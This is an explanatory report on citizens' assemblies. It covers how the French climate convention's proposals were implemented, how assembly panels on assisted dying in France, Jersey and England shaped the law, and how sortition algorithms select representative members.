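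The one constitutional referendum that Macron had accepted never took place. It would have added a sentence to Article 1 saying that the Republic "guarantees" the preservation of biodiversity and the environment and the fight against climate change. Members of the convention had backed it with 85% in favour, according to Bürgerrat's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* (2020). Macron could submit the text, as he had promised, but a constitutional amendment needs the agreement of both chambers before it can go to voters, and he did not get it. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, calls the whole affair a cautionary tale about a state that makes a promise it cannot keep.

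### Five ways to count the same proposals

There have been at least five attempts to measure the follow-up to the convention's proposals. The government kept its own tally, which appears in a news story on Modern Ghana, and DW counted the proposals in the bill. The convention's members met again in February 2021 to grade the government's work. Three months later, Foulon and Delage's *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, written for the climate consultancy Carbone 4, compared the proposals with the bill. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) assessed the follow-up in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*.

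| Who counted | When | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | February 2021 | Proposals it considered finished or in progress | 75 done, 71 under way |
| DW | February 2021 | Proposals included in the climate bill | About 40% |
| The members | February 2021 | Their own opinion of the follow-up | 3.3 out of 10 |
| Foulon and Delage | May 2021 | How closely the amended bill matched the proposals | 18 unchanged, 26 absent, the rest in part |
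| Averchenkova and colleagues | 2025 | Recommendations that the state had carried out | 20% implemented, 51% in modified form |

The government's two figures add up to 146, the number of proposals left after Macron refused three. The government therefore counted every remaining proposal as either done or "under way", including any that ministers had quietly dropped. Réseau Action Climat, a network of French climate groups, listed 12 measures that the government described as partly or fully implemented but that the network could not find in the 2021 finance bill.

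DW's figure has the opposite fault. DW reported that more than half of the proposals "were dropped" from the climate law, and many readers will have taken this to mean that the government had abandoned them. But the government had put some measures into the budget, decrees and the economic recovery plan that followed the lockdown. For example, the finance law for 2021 already included a higher tax on fuel for leisure flying. DW's figure is also uncertain. According to the Modern Ghana story, about 40 proposals went into the bill, or 27% of 149, and one of these numbers may be a garbled version of the other.

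Members rated their satisfaction with the government's follow-up. Of the 123 registered for the vote, 96 gave a valid mark, and the average was 3.3. Giraudet and colleagues noticed that about 20 members gave zero on this question and on many individual measures, however much the government had done on them, and suspect a deliberate protest. Without those ballots, the average rises to about 4.2, which is still poor. Members gave an average of 2.5 when asked whether the follow-up would allow France to meet the 40% target in a fair way. They were more positive about the idea that citizens' assemblies can improve democratic life, which they gave 7.6. They voted five months before the law passed, so they were judging the bill rather than the final law.

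Foulon and Delage found some trace of 123 proposals in the bill, or 83%, whereas DW had found about 40%. Parliament amended the bill between the two counts, but those changes are very unlikely to have doubled the convention's share of the text. More likely, Foulon and Delage counted a proposal as partly adopted when the bill addressed the same subject much more weakly. They were not trying to flatter the government, as their article's subtitle refers to "broken promises".

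The study by Averchenkova and colleagues is the best guide to the final outcome, because it covers every route to implementation and comes four years after the law. By its count, about 30 proposals took effect as written, about 76 in modified form and about 43 not at all. The shares of complete successes (20%) and complete failures (29%) are both higher than in Foulon and Delage's count (12% and 17%). That would make sense if the budget and decrees carried out some proposals that the bill left out, while some promises in the bill were not kept. The European Climate Foundation commissioned the study, and it appeared with the Knowledge Network on Climate Assemblies, which Smith coordinates. People who work to improve climate assemblies would presumably like to find that they have an effect, but the 20% figure does not look inflated by that hope.

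The assessment then depends on the large middle category of "modified" proposals, a label that can cover either a sensible legal correction or a change that defeats the proposal's purpose. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the bill set the limit at two and a half hours. Foulon and Delage counted only five routes that the bill would affect, none of them profitable for Air France. The convention also wanted a tax penalty on cars heavier than 1,400 kg. The government introduced one that starts at 1,800 kg and exempts electric and hybrid cars.

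Before the convention's members voted, its expert advisers rated each government response for them in the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat's *Tableau du Groupe d'appui* (2021). They rated the flight proposal "partially implemented" and the car proposal "not implemented", although in both cases the government had accepted the principle and loosened the threshold. The car proposal would also have imposed a much steeper penalty on emissions, which may explain its lower rating, but another careful person could easily have rated it "partially implemented".

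The advisers' ratings for the 21 housing proposals show how much the success rate depends on such choices. They rated one proposal as implemented, 11 as partially implemented and three as "very partially" implemented. Of the other six, three were not implemented, two were not implemented yet, and one was for something the law already allowed. The success rate is 5% if only full implementation counts, and 71% if partial and "very partial" implementation count too. The members gave housing 3.4, their lowest mark for any theme.

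All these counts also give every proposal equal weight. Training lorry drivers to use less fuel, which the advisers rated as implemented, counts as much as renovating the country's housing.

### From a duty to renovate to a ban on renting

The renovation proposal was one of the convention's most ambitious. French homes carry an energy rating from A to G, and the members wanted to require owner-occupiers and landlords to renovate to roughly A or B. Blocks of flats rated F or G would have until 2030, and those rated D or E until 2040. Owners of houses would have to renovate when the property changed hands. Owners who did not comply would face penalties. Technical advisers estimated that the duty to renovate the worst homes would cost about €1 billion a year.

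The government did not accept the duty. Its bill required an energy audit when an owner sold a poorly rated house, but did not require the buyer to act on the result. For rented homes, it extended a freeze on rents and set a minimum energy rating from 2028. The minimum rating was not entirely new, because parliament had already voted in 2019 to get rid of the worst-rated homes by 2028. The convention's advisers rated the response "very partially implemented" and expected no economic effect beyond that of existing law.

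Réseau Action Climat's *Tableau comparatif* (2021) follows the text through parliament. The government opposed every amendment that would have restored a duty to renovate, including a conditional one. The National Assembly did add a timetable that banned landlords from letting homes rated G from 2025, F from 2028 and E from 2034. It also relaxed the definition of a high-performance renovation to accept a C rating. The Senate restored the requirement for an A or B rating but delayed the ban on E-rated homes until 2040. The final law kept the 2034 date.

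The members had asked for a duty on all owners but got a restriction on landlords, which was weaker and covered fewer homes. A landlord who wanted to keep letting a G-rated flat would still have to improve it. Foulon and Delage called the rental ban a major step forward but criticised its slow timetable.

The rental bans may not last. On 17 November 2026 the National Assembly voted to abolish them, a result that Journal de l'Agence's *Location des passoires thermiques* (2026) describes as a surprise. The amendment came from the far-right Rassemblement National and passed by 108 votes to 102, according to Batiweb's *DPE : la fin des interdictions de location ?*. A week later the Assembly passed the wider housing bill at its first reading. 24matins' *Crise du logement* (2026) identifies the bans as the main point of dispute, and a joint committee of the two chambers can still change the text.

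A researcher classifying this proposal in 2021 would have called it modified, but one classifying it in 2027 could fairly call it a failure if the repeal survives. The label "modified" also credits the convention with a policy that parliament had partly adopted before the members first met. Most counts of implementation have both weaknesses, because they record the law on one day and cannot separate what an assembly caused from what would have happened anyway.

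### What the government chose to keep

Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favoured incentives over regulation. For example, the members had asked for a subsidy of up to €9,000 for a low-emission vehicle, and in 2021 a buyer who combined two schemes could get up to €12,000, although the government had already announced that the amounts would fall. The penalty for polluting cars, however, stayed far below the level the members had proposed. The government also provided more money for housing renovation but did not make renovation compulsory.

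Subsidies are easier to adopt than bans or penalties. They please the people who receive them, and nobody in particular feels the cost, especially in 2020 and 2021, when the recovery plan had billions to distribute. Bans and penalties have identifiable losers, some of them well organised. A campaigner who had helped organise the convention told DW that car makers' complaints had killed the tax on heavy vehicles. The convention had meant its measures to work together, so a government that keeps the subsidies and drops the obligations can report a respectable number of adopted proposals and still miss the emissions target by a wide margin, as the bill's own impact assessment predicted.

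Detailed proposals also did better than vague ones, even though a vague request is easier to satisfy on paper. For instance, the members asked for investment in river freight without naming a sum, and the advisers rated the proposal as implemented once the recovery plan included €175 million for waterways. Since detailed proposals still came out ahead, precision probably helps, perhaps because civil servants can put a finished text into a bill with little extra work. But the government put off a decision on a flight tax until after talks at European level, even though the members had supplied a full scale of charges and a legal text.

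A number of the convention's recommendations were not part of established political debate before it met. This is the strongest evidence that the convention had an influence of its own. It counts against the view that ministers simply picked out what they already wanted, since a government cannot have been planning something that nobody in politics was discussing. It doesn't show that those ideas cut emissions, and new ideas may well have been among the easiest to water down. In Missions Publiques' *Citizens’ assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope*, Smith said that the convention had more impact than most commentators believe.

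### Is this a normal result?

The broadest comparison is the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), which has implementation data for 55 lottery-based processes. Public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of these cases, all of them in 36%, and none in 11%. France carried out 20% of its convention's proposals in full, well below half, but 71% if modified proposals count too.

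The OECD figures also probably overstate how often recommendations are carried out. The 55 cases were fewer than a fifth of those the OECD had collected, and an authority that ignored its citizens' panel has little reason to track the recommendations. Many of the processes were local and dealt with a single plan or project. A town can carry out most of what 40 residents recommend for redesigning a park within a year or two, but no government could do that with 149 proposals to change how a country of 67 million people travels, eats and heats its homes.

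In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Font, Smith and colleagues followed 571 proposals from participatory processes run by local governments in Spain to see why some survive. These processes included participatory budgets, and most of the evidence does not come from citizens' assemblies. The design of a process made some difference, and better-run processes did better, but the nature of the proposal mattered more. Local governments were more likely to carry out proposals that were cheap, did not challenge existing policy and had support within the municipality.

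This is selective adoption, or cherry-picking, and the French case fits the pattern fairly well. The exception is cost, since the French government was more willing to spend money than to impose rules. The two findings may be compatible, because a town council with a fixed budget has little room for expensive proposals, while a national government borrowing heavily in a crisis may find a subsidy easier than a fight with landlords or car makers.

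A government can have good reasons to adopt only some of an assembly's proposals. Ministers, unlike assembly members, answer to voters for the whole of government policy, and some proposals are unlawful or duplicate existing rules. The convention's advisers pointed out, for example, that France could not regulate ships' engines in port by itself because the matter depends on international rules. But a government can also use such reasons as a pretext for rejecting proposals that are merely unpopular with its allies. Outsiders often cannot tell a prudent choice from a self-serving one unless ministers explain their decision on each proposal.

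Other national and international assemblies have had a similar or weaker effect. The UK climate assembly met in the first half of 2020, with about 110 members and a budget that the Carnegie Endowment (2020) puts at little more than a tenth of the French one. Six House of Commons committees commissioned it to inform their work. They could question ministers about its recommendations but could not enact them. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts the French convention, which had the role of a political chamber, with the British assembly, which advised one. Nobody had promised the British members that they would write the law, and no public quarrel like the one in France followed when they didn't.

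The Conference on the Future of Europe, which ended in May 2022, was larger than the French convention. The European Union (EU) brought together 800 citizens chosen by lottery in four panels, and some of them then worked with politicians in a joint assembly that agreed on 49 proposals containing more than 300 measures. Many of the measures matched work the EU was already doing, so it could easily report progress. The boldest, such as ending national vetoes in most areas, required changes to the EU's treaties. The European Parliament asked for a convention to revise them, but 13 member states had already warned against a hasty attempt, and by the end of 2024 national leaders had not called one.

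Germany's parliament set a smaller agenda, asking 160 citizens to consider food policy. In early 2024 they presented only nine recommendations, headed by free lunches for all children in schools and nurseries. Parliament debated the report and sent it to its committees. Despite the short list, the main recommendation had not become law by the time the parliamentary term ended with an early election, which followed the collapse of the governing coalition that November. School meals are also largely a matter for Germany's regional governments, so parliament had asked for advice it could not fully act on.

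*Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), from the Centre for Climate Change and Social Transformations (CAST) in Britain, also finds that national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence so far, and suggests that their recommendations may be difficult to absorb into policy processes. On this evidence, the French convention did at least as well as most assemblies of its size and ambition. The gap between the promise and the result was larger than elsewhere mainly because Macron had promised so much.

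### Does a duty to reply help?

One remedy for selective adoption is to make governments explain their choices, and France had a version of this. The prime minister's letter recommended that members meet again to assess the government's response. They did so in February 2021, holding 58 votes with the advisers' ratings available to them. This worked well as scrutiny because it produced a public record of what ministers had done with each proposal, without which the renovation duty would be much harder to trace. But the bad marks did not change the government's mind, and in the following months it continued to reject amendments that would have restored the duty.

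Ireland's government likewise replied to every report of the Convention on the Constitution but held few of the referendums the convention had recommended. A duty to reply, if someone enforces it, makes silence more embarrassing, but a minister can fulfil that duty by rejecting the recommendations.

Giraudet and colleagues want the commissioning body to set out, before an assembly begins, exactly how it will deal with the results, so that members know what they are working towards. The French promise of "without filter" sounded like such a commitment but left the important points open, including who would decide whether a proposal was developed enough and whether the government could rewrite it. British Columbia's promise to hold a referendum on the voting system its assembly recommended was much clearer, and the government kept it.

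Smith partly blames short political memories and the lack of any mechanism to follow up. A one-off assembly dissolves when it reports. Some of the French members founded an association, Les 150, to monitor what became of their work, but it had no official standing. Ministers also change, and a new one may see little reason to honour a predecessor's experiment.

A permanent body is meant to fix this. The best known is in East Belgium, a small German-speaking region whose parliament created it by law in 2019. A Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former assembly members, serves for 18 months. It chooses the topics, calls an assembly of 25 to 50 residents on each, and tracks what happens to the recommendations. The regional parliament and government must discuss the recommendations in public with the assembly members, say which they will carry out, give reasons for any refusal,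 and later report on progress.

This avoids several of the problems that arose in France. The Council still exists after the minister who made the promise has left, and because citizens set the agenda, politicians can't limit assemblies to subjects on which they expect to like the recommendations. It is harder to say whether East Belgium's government adopts more recommendations as a result, because there have been only a handful of assemblies and nobody knows how their recommendations would have fared without the law. All the parties in the regional parliament voted for the system, so it had the political support from the beginning that other assemblies lacked. The region also has only about 80,000 inhabitants, so a politician who rejects a recommendation has a fair chance of meeting one of the citizens who wrote it.

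## What happened when assemblies took up assisted dying?

Citizens' panels in France, Jersey and England have all voted by more than two to one to allow assisted dying. France and Jersey then legalised it, on narrower terms than their panels wanted, while England has not. The French convention is the most useful to study because its report gave the minority's reasons at length and included detailed vote counts, so anyone can compare what the members wanted with what parliament passed.

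Assisted dying covers two acts. In assisted suicide, the patient takes a lethal substance. In euthanasia, someone else, usually a doctor, administers it.

### One question, 27 days

French law already allowed doctors to keep a dying patient under deep sedation until death, but only when death was near and treatment could not relieve the suffering. In September 2022 the national ethics committee advised that France could ethically permit assisted dying if it also improved palliative care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure. President Macron announced a citizens' convention the same day. His prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, asked it a single question, whether the framework for end-of-life care suited the different situations that arise or should change.

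The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory body, ran the convention. The report of the Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie (2023) describes 184 members aged 20 to 87, who met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023. None dropped out. According to CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026), they heard more than 60 speakers, including leaders of five religious communities, philosophers, nurses, palliative-care doctors, people caring for relatives, and specialists from the Netherlands, Quebec, Oregon and Italy. Members first worked in randomly mixed groups, and later with people who shared their opinion.

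The government promised these members less than it had promised the climate convention. Borne said their recommendations would "serve to inform the government", and no legal committee helped them draft a law, according to *Draft law on assisted dying after citizens' assembly* (2026).

In the final votes, 75.6% of members voted to open access to assisted dying and 23.2% voted against. Larger majorities said that the existing framework did not suit every situation (82%) and wanted to improve it (97%), but these votes are weak evidence of support for assisted dying, since a member who only wanted more palliative care could have voted the same way.

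### How the report treated disagreement

The report gives the case for assisted dying and then the case against, both in the members' own words. Supporters wanted to respect patients' freedom of choice and to help people whom sedation could not. Opponents gave five reasons for refusing:

- Few patients or doctors know the existing law well, and 21 of France's départements have no palliative-care unit, so the country should apply that law properly before writing another.
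- Vulnerable people might ask to die under pressure from relatives, or as a cry for help.
- The change could drive staff out of a health service already in crisis.
- It would weaken solidarity and make some sick people feel that they were a burden.
- Any conditions would erode over time, because each group they excluded could call the exclusion discriminatory.

The opponents also said that some of them had reached this view because health workers' testimony had moved them, foreign examples had not convinced them, and some of the other side's arguments, especially about minors, had put them off.

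The report treated disagreements within the majority in the same way. Members formed eight opinion groups, and each group with a distinct case wrote its own text. One group wanted only the full application of existing law, four wanted assisted dying under medical conditions, and three wanted it for anyone of sound judgement who asked. In the votes, 71% supported access with conditions and 22% supported access without any. Members also chose the form that they thought most suitable:

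| Preferred form | Share of members |
|---|---|
| None (opposed to assisted dying) | 18% |
| Assisted suicide only | 10% |
| Assisted suicide, with euthanasia as an exception | 28% |
| Either, as the patient chooses | 40% |
| Euthanasia only | 3% |
| Abstained | 1% |

Free choice was the most popular option but fell short of a majority. The middle position was assisted suicide with euthanasia as an exception, since 28% of members wanted something more restrictive and 40% wanted something less restrictive. The 3% who wanted only euthanasia are hard to place, but they are too few to change this. On this question 18% declared themselves opposed, compared with 23% in the main vote, so some opponents probably stated a second preference.

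Members approved the report as a whole, with 92% in favour. If roughly the same people took part in both votes, about two-thirds or more of the opponents endorsed a report whose main conclusion they rejected. One likely reason is that the report gave space to their arguments. Another is that it contained 65 proposals for improving end-of-life care, most of which well over three-quarters of the members supported.

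This openness left parliament with less guidance. The report contained no settled position on minors, psychological suffering or how close to death a patient must be. It listed 19 possible sets of access rules, each scored out of five by the members. Members who later appeared before an Assemblée nationale committee acknowledged that parliament would decide whether to take up their 65 proposals.

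### Three years to a law

Macron met the members on 3 April 2023 and promised a bill by the end of the summer, along with a ten-year plan for palliative care, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La convention citoyenne favorable à une aide active à mourir sous conditions*. Yaël Braun-Pivet, the president of the National Assembly, told them that their statements were "our compass", according to the same newspaper's *La convention citoyenne donne son feu vert*. The bill did not arrive until April 2024. The National Assembly had been debating it for less than two weeks when Macron dissolved it on 9 June, after the European elections. The process then had to start again.

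In January 2025 the new prime minister, François Bayrou, decided to split the bill into one on palliative care and one on assisted dying. Les 184, an association of former members, protested that Macron had promised a single law and that the convention had treated the two subjects together. Nearly 200 members of parliament also asked Bayrou not to separate them. Bayrou argued that parliamentarians should be able to vote differently on each subject. This was a reasonable point, and separate votes would have suited the convention's minority, who mostly wanted better palliative care without assisted dying.

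The National Assembly passed both bills in May 2025. The conservative-majority Senate rejected assisted dying in January 2026, and the Assembly passed it again in February. Two more Senate readings and a joint committee failed to produce an agreed text, so the government used a constitutional rule that gives the Assembly the final decision. On 15 July 2026 the Assembly adopted the law by 291 votes to 241 (Crellin, 2026, *France's parliament passes assisted dying law*). That was 55% of the votes for and against, a much narrower margin than in the convention.

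The prime minister, the president of the Senate and groups of parliamentarians then referred the law to the Constitutional Council. In a statement on info.gouv.fr, the government listed three concerns: whether patients had long enough to change their minds, how the law protected adults under legal guardianship, and how its conscience clause would work.

On 14 August the Council upheld the law with three reservations, which limit how it may be applied. AP-HP's *Décision n° 2026-910 DC du 14 août 2026* (2026), a summary by the legal department of Paris's public hospitals, lists them. Doctors must consider what a protected adult's guardian says. No pharmacist has to prepare or supply the lethal substance. A private institution may refuse to allow the procedure on its premises if the procedure clearly conflicts with its mission and others can meet local needs. The law is dated 18 August, but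 AP-HP's *Loi n° 2026-794 du 18 août 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can use it until the government publishes the implementing decrees.

### What parliament kept and changed

The table compares the convention's positions with the law, using the text of the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l’aide à mourir* (2026) and the two AP-HP summaries.

| Issue | Convention (2023) | Law (2026) |
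|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Stressed incurable illness and untreatable suffering more than closeness to death | Citizens and stable residents with a grave, incurable and life-threatening illness in an advanced or terminal phase, and suffering linked to it |
| Who administers the substance | 40% for free choice, 28% for the patient with exceptions | The patient, or a doctor or nurse if the patient is physically unable |
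| Minors | Divided | Excluded |
| Patients who cannot express a wish | 65% would accept a request for euthanasia through advance instructions or a trusted person | Excluded |
| Psychological suffering | Unresolved | Not enough by itself |
| Untried treatments | 55% (assisted suicide) and 60% (euthanasia) wanted every other option to have failed first | A patient who refuses or stops treatment can qualify if the suffering is unbearable |
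| Conscience clause | 78% (assisted suicide) and 76% (euthanasia) in favour | Covers doctors, nurses and pharmacists |
| Control commission | Majorities for checks both before and after the death | Checks afterwards |
| Palliative care | 65 proposals on end-of-life care in the same report | A separate law |

The law is narrower than the convention's position on most of these points. Where the members had not agreed, parliament chose the more restrictive option. For example, members scored two versions of the same access rules, which differed only in whether minors could receive euthanasia in exceptional cases. The version that included minors scored 3.33 out of 5 and the adults-only version 3.07, so members slightly favoured an exception that parliament refused.

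Parliament also went against some clear majorities. The law denies euthanasia to people who requested it in advance instructions but can no longer express a wish, although 65% of members would have accepted such requests. Most members wanted assisted dying to be a last resort, but the law is more permissive and lets patients qualify even if they decline a treatment they haven't tried.

An earlier version of the bill let patients choose who would administer the substance, which was the convention's most popular option. Parliament later changed this to self-administration, with an exception for people who physically cannot do it. Catherine Vautrin, then health minister, said this would ensure the decision was the patient's own, as the convention members who supported only assisted suicide had also argued. The result closely matches the convention's middle position, which only 28% of members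 had put first.

The outcome of the proposals on palliative care is harder to judge. Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative au droit à l'aide à mourir* lists the separate palliative-care text under the number 2026-404, so parliament did legislate. But the members' main complaint was that hospitals and doctors did not fully apply France's existing laws for lack of money, staff and training, which a new law does not supply by itself.

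### Was the answer decided in advance?

Jean Leonetti, a doctor who co-wrote the 2016 law on sedation, complained that the answer was already settled because Macron had promised a new law before the convention began. Macron had campaigned in 2022 on changing the law, and when the final vote passed he called it a commitment honoured. A sceptic could add that the convention's steering body included members of the ethics committee, which had just endorsed assisted dying in principle.

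There are fair replies to this criticism. Borne's question did not mention assisted dying, and members could answer that France only needed better palliative care, as nearly a quarter did. The witness list does not look slanted towards legalisation. The opponents wrote that the health workers and experts they heard had largely refused to end patients' lives, which suggests the majority reached its view despite much of the medical testimony. The briefing material is harder to assess because a national centre under the health ministry compiled it, but it included a comparison of both sides' arguments.

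Leonetti's criticism applies more to the government than to the assembly's members. Macron's promise probably made a bill likely whatever they decided, but there is little sign that it determined how they voted.

The convention's composition is another weak point. Apouey, Pénigaud and Santoro conclude in *Citizens' Convention on End-of-Life (France, 2022–2023)* that it was not really representative of the population. It matched France on sex, age and region but overrepresented graduates, managers and residents of large urban areas. The convention's report claims only that the members illustrated the diversity of French society, which is easier to defend.

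The imbalance does not seem to have made the convention more favourable to assisted dying than the public was. In an Ifop poll from January 2026, 87% of respondents wanted people at the end of life to be able to choose between palliative care and assisted dying, compared with 76% in the convention. The comparison is rough, because the poll came almost three years later and offered people a "choice", which is an attractive way to put the question.

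Some of the strongest opposition came from people who would have to carry out the law. Thirteen professional associations, which said they represented two-thirds of France's medical care workers, responded that legalisation would turn the idea of care into its opposite. Because the convention's members were chosen by lottery, doctors and nurses had no more weight in it than anyone else. The convention answered their objections with a conscience clause, which did not satisfy them all. After the Constitutional Council's decision, the French palliative-care society SFAP noted in *Aide à mourir* (2026) that the Council's three reservations matched its own warnings, but regretted that the Council had dismissed its other objections.

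### Jersey and England

Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, convened a citizens' jury in 2021. *Draft law on assisted dying after citizens' assembly* gives the jury's results as percentages, which correspond to 18 of 23 jurors (78.3%) favouring assisted dying. Sixteen jurors wanted it to cover people with either a terminal illness or unbearable suffering, and five wanted to limit it to the terminally ill.

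Jersey's parliament backed a law by 32 votes to 16 in February 2026. The law received Royal Assent in July, and the government expects the service to begin in late 2027 (Curphey, *Assisted dying has been legalised in the first jurisdiction*, 2026). It covers only people with a terminal illness and a life expectancy of six months, or 12 for a neurodegenerative disease (The Irish Times, *Assisted dying close to becoming law in Jersey*, 2026). Jersey's politicians therefore chose the eligibility rule favoured by five jurors over the one favoured by sixteen.

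In England the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent research body, ran a jury on its own initiative in 2024, and 20 of the 28 jurors agreed that the law should change. A bill by the MP Kim Leadbeater later passed the House of Commons but ran out of time in the House of Lords, according to Evangelicals Now's *MPs vote against assisted suicide bill*. The MP Lauren Edwards introduced an almost identical bill in June 2026. It would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live apply for an assisted death, with the approval of two doctors and an expert panel. MPs rejected it on 11 September by 286 votes to 270, as Hits Radio's *MPs reject attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales* reports, so assisted dying remains illegal in both countries.

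Two years after the Nuffield jury, the Institute for Government evidently thought the public had not yet had a proper say (*The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns*, 2026). Parliament had not asked for the jury and did not have to respond to it.

Support on the three panels was between 71% and 78%, so their votes cannot explain why the legal outcomes differ. Official backing may have helped in France and Jersey, where governments had set up the panels. In England, individual MPs had to introduce the bills, and nine MPs switching sides would have reversed the September result. Three cases are too few to conclude much more.

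### Did the convention drive the French law?

Prior public opinion and Macron's promise probably mattered more than the convention. French polls had consistently shown support for wider choice at the end of life. Olivier Falorni, the bill's author, spoke of "14 years of parliamentary battles", most of which took place before the convention met. The ethics committee had also already outlined who should qualify: adults with a serious and incurable disease who had suffering that treatment could not relieve and were expected to die in the medium term. The law's conditions are similar. The French convention deserves less credit for the decision to legislate than the Irish assembly on abortion, because Macron had made his promise before the convention began, while most Irish politicians had avoided committing themselves until the assembly reported.

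The best place to look for the convention's influence is the law's exception for euthanasia. The ethics committee had left parliament to decide what to do about people who physically cannot take the substance themselves. 68% of the convention's members wanted to combine assisted suicide with some form of euthanasia, and the law does so. Parliament might have added the exception anyway, since without it the most disabled patients would have had no access. In April 2024 Macron told the members that they had "steered the decision", but he had created the convention and had reason to praise it.

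Asking a single question made the outcome easier to check. France would either legalise assisted dying or not, so ministers could not claim success by counting dozens of minor measures, as they had with the climate convention. The outcome of the 65 proposals on end-of-life care is harder to check, because a government can adopt only the ones it prefers.

Recording the minority's views seems to have helped more inside the convention than outside it. Most of the opponents there endorsed the final report, but the Senate resisted the law to the end, and 241 members of the National Assembly voted against it. Politicians could, however, see from the published disagreements where a compromise might lie. If the report had given only the most popular option, it would have recommended a free choice between assisted suicide and euthanasia, without showing that more than half of the members had preferred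 something else.

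## Do the members resemble the public?

Members of citizens' assemblies usually match the public fairly closely in age, sex and region. The match is looser for education and occupation, and members' opinions on the assembly's question are often skewed, mainly because attendance is voluntary.

### From 300,000 phone numbers to 159 members

The French climate convention chose its members in the usual two stages, random invitations followed by a constrained lottery among the volunteers. According to Giraudet and colleagues, recruiters started with 300,000 randomly generated phone numbers and reached 11,400 people, whom they asked about their circumstances and willingness to take part. From those who said yes, they selected 190, trying to fill quotas for age, sex, education, region, type of settlement and occupation. They summoned 178 of the 190. Ten never appeared, eight dropped out, 56 came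 to some sessions and 104 came to all. The official number of participants was 159.

The quotas worked only approximately, as a comparison of the members at the first session with the French population shows:

| Group | Population | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals | 9.2% | 13.8% |
| Clerks and skilled service employees | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| Skilled industrial workers | 13.3% | 8.2% |
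| No diploma | 27.6% | 23.9% |
| Education beyond the baccalaureate | 25.9% | 28.3% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 24.1% | 30.2% |
| Living in the Paris region | 17.9% | 25.2% |
| Living in a rural area | 17.0% | 13.8% |

In a panel of 159, these percentages amount to about 22 managers and professionals, rather than a proportional 15, and about 13 skilled industrial workers, rather than 21. A lottery without quotas would produce so few industrial workers only 3 or 4% of the time, and quotas are supposed to make such a shortfall even less likely. This shortage was awkward for a body set up after a revolt over fuel taxes.

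### Fair chances from an unbalanced pool

Quotas also give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose a panel of 100 needs 40 graduates and 60 non-graduates, and 700 of the 1,000 volunteers are graduates. A plain lottery would give everyone a 10% chance and fill about 70 seats with graduates. To meet the quotas, organisers must give each graduate a 5.7% chance (40 in 700) and each non-graduate a 20% chance (60 in 300).

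This apparent unfairness to graduates makes up for an imbalance at the invitation stage. If organisers sent 30,000 letters to a public that is 40% graduates, 12,000 went to graduates and 18,000 to other people. A graduate who received a letter had a 40 in 12,000 chance of getting a seat, and anyone else who received one had a 60 in 18,000 chance, which are both 0.33%. The quota therefore gives the two groups equal chances overall, although within each group the seats go only to people willing to volunteer.

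Real panels have quotas for several traits at once, and some volunteers belong to the group overrepresented among volunteers on nearly all of them. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) examined such people's chances of selection in ten real lotteries. The older software it tested, which the British recruiter Sortition Foundation had used, picked members one at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. It generally found a valid panel but did not take each volunteer's chance of selection into account. In the largest pool, 1,727 people were competing for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%, and at least one of them had a chance of 0.03% or less.

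Their replacement, called Leximin, makes volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. It raises the lowest chance as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. There are too many valid panels to list, so the program starts with a few and works out the fairest way to divide the probability among them. It then adds another panel that would make the division fairer and recalculates, repeating this until no other panel would help. Finally, it draws one panel at random using the resulting probabilities. In the pool of 1,727, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%. In each of the ten lotteries, between 13% and 56% of volunteers had a lower chance under the old method than anyone has under Leximin.

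The method also lets organisers hold the final draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, they used it to produce a numbered list of 1,000 valid panels, then chose one by drawing three digits with lottery machines. Volunteers could check their chances of being selected by looking up how many of the panels included them.

Leximin is vulnerable because volunteers describe themselves and may lie. Organisers can check someone's age or address, but not their opinions. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-seat climate panel with two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change and eight for people who are more concerned. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned, so if they all answer honestly, each has a chance of 8 in 96, or about 8%. If one of them claims to be less concerned, they compete with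 only four others for two seats and have a 40% chance. If chosen, they take a seat meant for someone who is less concerned. Any method that enforces the quotas gives volunteers some incentive to lie, but Leximin can make it much stronger. In certain pools, a volunteer who claims a rare combination of traits is certain to get a seat.

To limit this, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) propose a "Goldilocks" method in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* that penalises both very low and very high chances of selection. On real data, its lowest and highest chances were both close to the best achievable. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, don't try to equalise individual chances and instead draw at random from all the panels that satisfy the quotas, which they managed for 78 of 86 real lotteries. Some volunteers again have very low chances, but the panels contain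 about a tenth more distinct combinations of traits than Leximin's. This variety is useful because a panel can have the right share of women and the right share of young people but too few young women, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out.

No algorithm can make up for people who are missing from the pool. De Azevedo and Gölz compared four methods on 47 lotteries. Under each method, the typical lottery included at least one volunteer who was practically certain of a seat.

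### What 100 seats can represent

Even if everyone invited agreed to come, 100 people would be a rough sample of a country. When the public is evenly divided on a proposal, the standard error of the panel's split is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 9.8 points, so about 95 panels in 100 would start with between 40 and 60 supporters of the proposal. A split of 55–45 or wider, in either direction, would occur about 37% of the time. A narrow majority on the first day is therefore very weak evidence of which side is ahead in the country.

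A panel can easily have no members from a small minority. If a group makes up 1% of the population, the chance that a panel of 100 includes none of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. With 150 members the chance is still 22%, and the margin of error on an evenly divided question falls only to 8 points.

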